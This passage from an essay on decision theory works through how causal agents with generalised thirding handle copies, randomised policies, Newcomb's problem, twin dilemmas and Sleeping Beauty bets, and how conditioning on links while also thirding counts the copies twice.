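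The commenters examine a version with a smaller prize in which the copies can randomise independently. All three share a payoff of 5 if at least two press, minus 1 for every press. If each presses with probability P, the expected payoff is

V(P) = 5(3P² − 2P³) − 3P.

Their expected payoff is highest at P = 0.887, where it is 2.16, slightly more than the 2 they get by all pressing for certain. If one copy takes the others' probability of pressing as fixed, her press decides the outcome when exactly one of the other two presses. This has probability 2P(1 − P), so her expected gain from pressing is 10P(1 − P) − 1.

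| Others' probability of pressing | Chance that her press decides | Her gain from pressing | Payoff if all use this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.113 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.887 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

At P = 0.887, she is indifferent between pressing and never pressing, because each gives her 2.162. One commenter had calculated 2.262 for never pressing, which would have led her to abandon the best policy, but another found an error in the sum. A causal agent therefore has no reason to leave the best shared policy, but she has no reason to leave the policy of never pressing either.

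The indifference follows from maximizing V. As P rises, V changes at the rate 3 × (10P(1 − P) − 1), which is the number of copies times one copy's gain from pressing. At the best probability strictly between 0 and 1, this rate must be zero, so the gain is zero too.

A commenter pointed to a general theorem behind this. It applies to memoryless environments, where an agent chooses at several points without remembering earlier ones and must use the same probabilities whenever she observes the same thing. The theorem assumes that she follows generalised thirding, which makes her probability of being at a given decision point proportional to how often she expects that point to occur. It also assumes that she considers the causal effect of changing her act only at her present point. Under these assumptions, she has no reason to depart from any policy that is best in advance. Cooper, Oesterheld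 and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the result to Piccione and Rubinstein (1997).

The reason is that if an agent raises the probability of an act very slightly at every point, the change is very unlikely to make a difference at two points at once. The total effect is therefore the sum of the separate effects, weighted by how often each point occurs. If the policy is already the best, no such change can improve it. But the test covers only small changes, so the policy of never pressing also passes. The test does not help the original deterministic copies, who cannot make small changes in their probabilities.

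### A causal agent who may be a copy

Generalised thirding lets causal theorists get some of the benefits of a link without adding one to the causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Cooper and colleagues give this a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, and if she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

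In the twin dilemma, suppose the agent might be making either twin's choice but cares only about the first twin's payoff. If each twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating lowers the first twin's payoff by 1 + p when the agent is the first twin, and raises it by 4 − p when she is the second. At even odds, the average gain is (3 − 2p)/2, which is positive for every p, so she cooperates. But this result assumes that she cares only about the first twin's payoff even if she is the second twin. Ordinary twins each know who they are and want a good payoff for themselves, so a causal theorist can reject the argument's assumptions.

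Cooper and colleagues test the method on links that are harder to treat as copying. Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma in which joint defection pays 2. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

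The same function results if Theodora simulates Dorothea three times and then follows the majority with probability 5/6. There are six simulations over the two occasions, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. Given these probabilities, a causal agent has no reason to change its policy if it cooperates with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88.

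Judged in advance, the last policy is the best, worth about 2.19 to Dorothea. Always defecting is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy. As in the best-of-3 problem, the best policy is consistent with the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs do not lead her to it.

An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the dependence is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can also assign suitable probabilities without simulating the whole problem. If it is discontinuous, no reasonable theory of where the agent might be makes the best policy acceptable to a causal agent in every case. The copies' random choices must also be independent given their policies. Many logical links break these conditions. For example,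 a predictor may change its prediction if the agent randomises at all, or copies may share a pseudorandom generator.

### Counting the copies twice

Generalised thirding suits a causal agent because she credits her act only with its effects at one decision point. An agent who conditions on a link between her copies also credits her act with what the other copies do. If she also uses thirding, she counts the copies twice.

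The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier awakening. Each time she wakes, she can accept a bet that pays $1 on tails and costs $x on heads. Under thirding, she gives tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. If she accepts, she expects to accept at every awakening, so she values the bet at

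2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $x.

This is positive for any x below 4, so she will accept odds of up to 4 : 1. Before the experiment, the policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $x, which is positive only for x below 2. If x is 3, she thinks at each awakening that accepting gains her 33 cents, but the policy loses her an average of 50 cents per experiment. Her calculation at each awakening counts the second awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the $2.

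She can avoid the double counting by removing either count. If she keeps thirding but treats her act as settling the bet at only one awakening, the bet is worth 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $x. If she treats her act as settling the bet at every awakening but leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, the bet is worth what it was before the experiment. Both methods give the correct limit of $2. The problem arises when the number of copies linked to her depends on the fact she is betting on. It does not arise in the twin dilemma, because there are two twins whatever the agent believes.

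That can happen even if the total number of copies is fixed. Suppose 100 copies care about their total winnings and consult separate devices about the same mathematical claim, and each device is right nine times in ten. The claim starts at even odds, and the agent's device reports that it is true. About 90 copies see this report if the claim is true, and about 10 see it if the claim is false. She updates to odds of 9:1, then multiplies by 9 again because nine times as many copies bet with her if the claim is true. She therefore accepts odds of up to 81:1, although the policy is worth following only up to 9:1.

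The fault affects every encoding that lets one supposed output determine what all the copies do, and *Operationalizing FDT* finds it in both functional and evidential decision theory. It therefore advises agents never to update on observations. They keep their original probabilities, and the evidence affects their decisions only through the number of copies who have seen it and will act with them. The essay still allows agents to update to some extent on logical arguments, so it has to distinguish an argument that an agent works through in her head from the same result shown on a calculator. It calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly but offers no better one.
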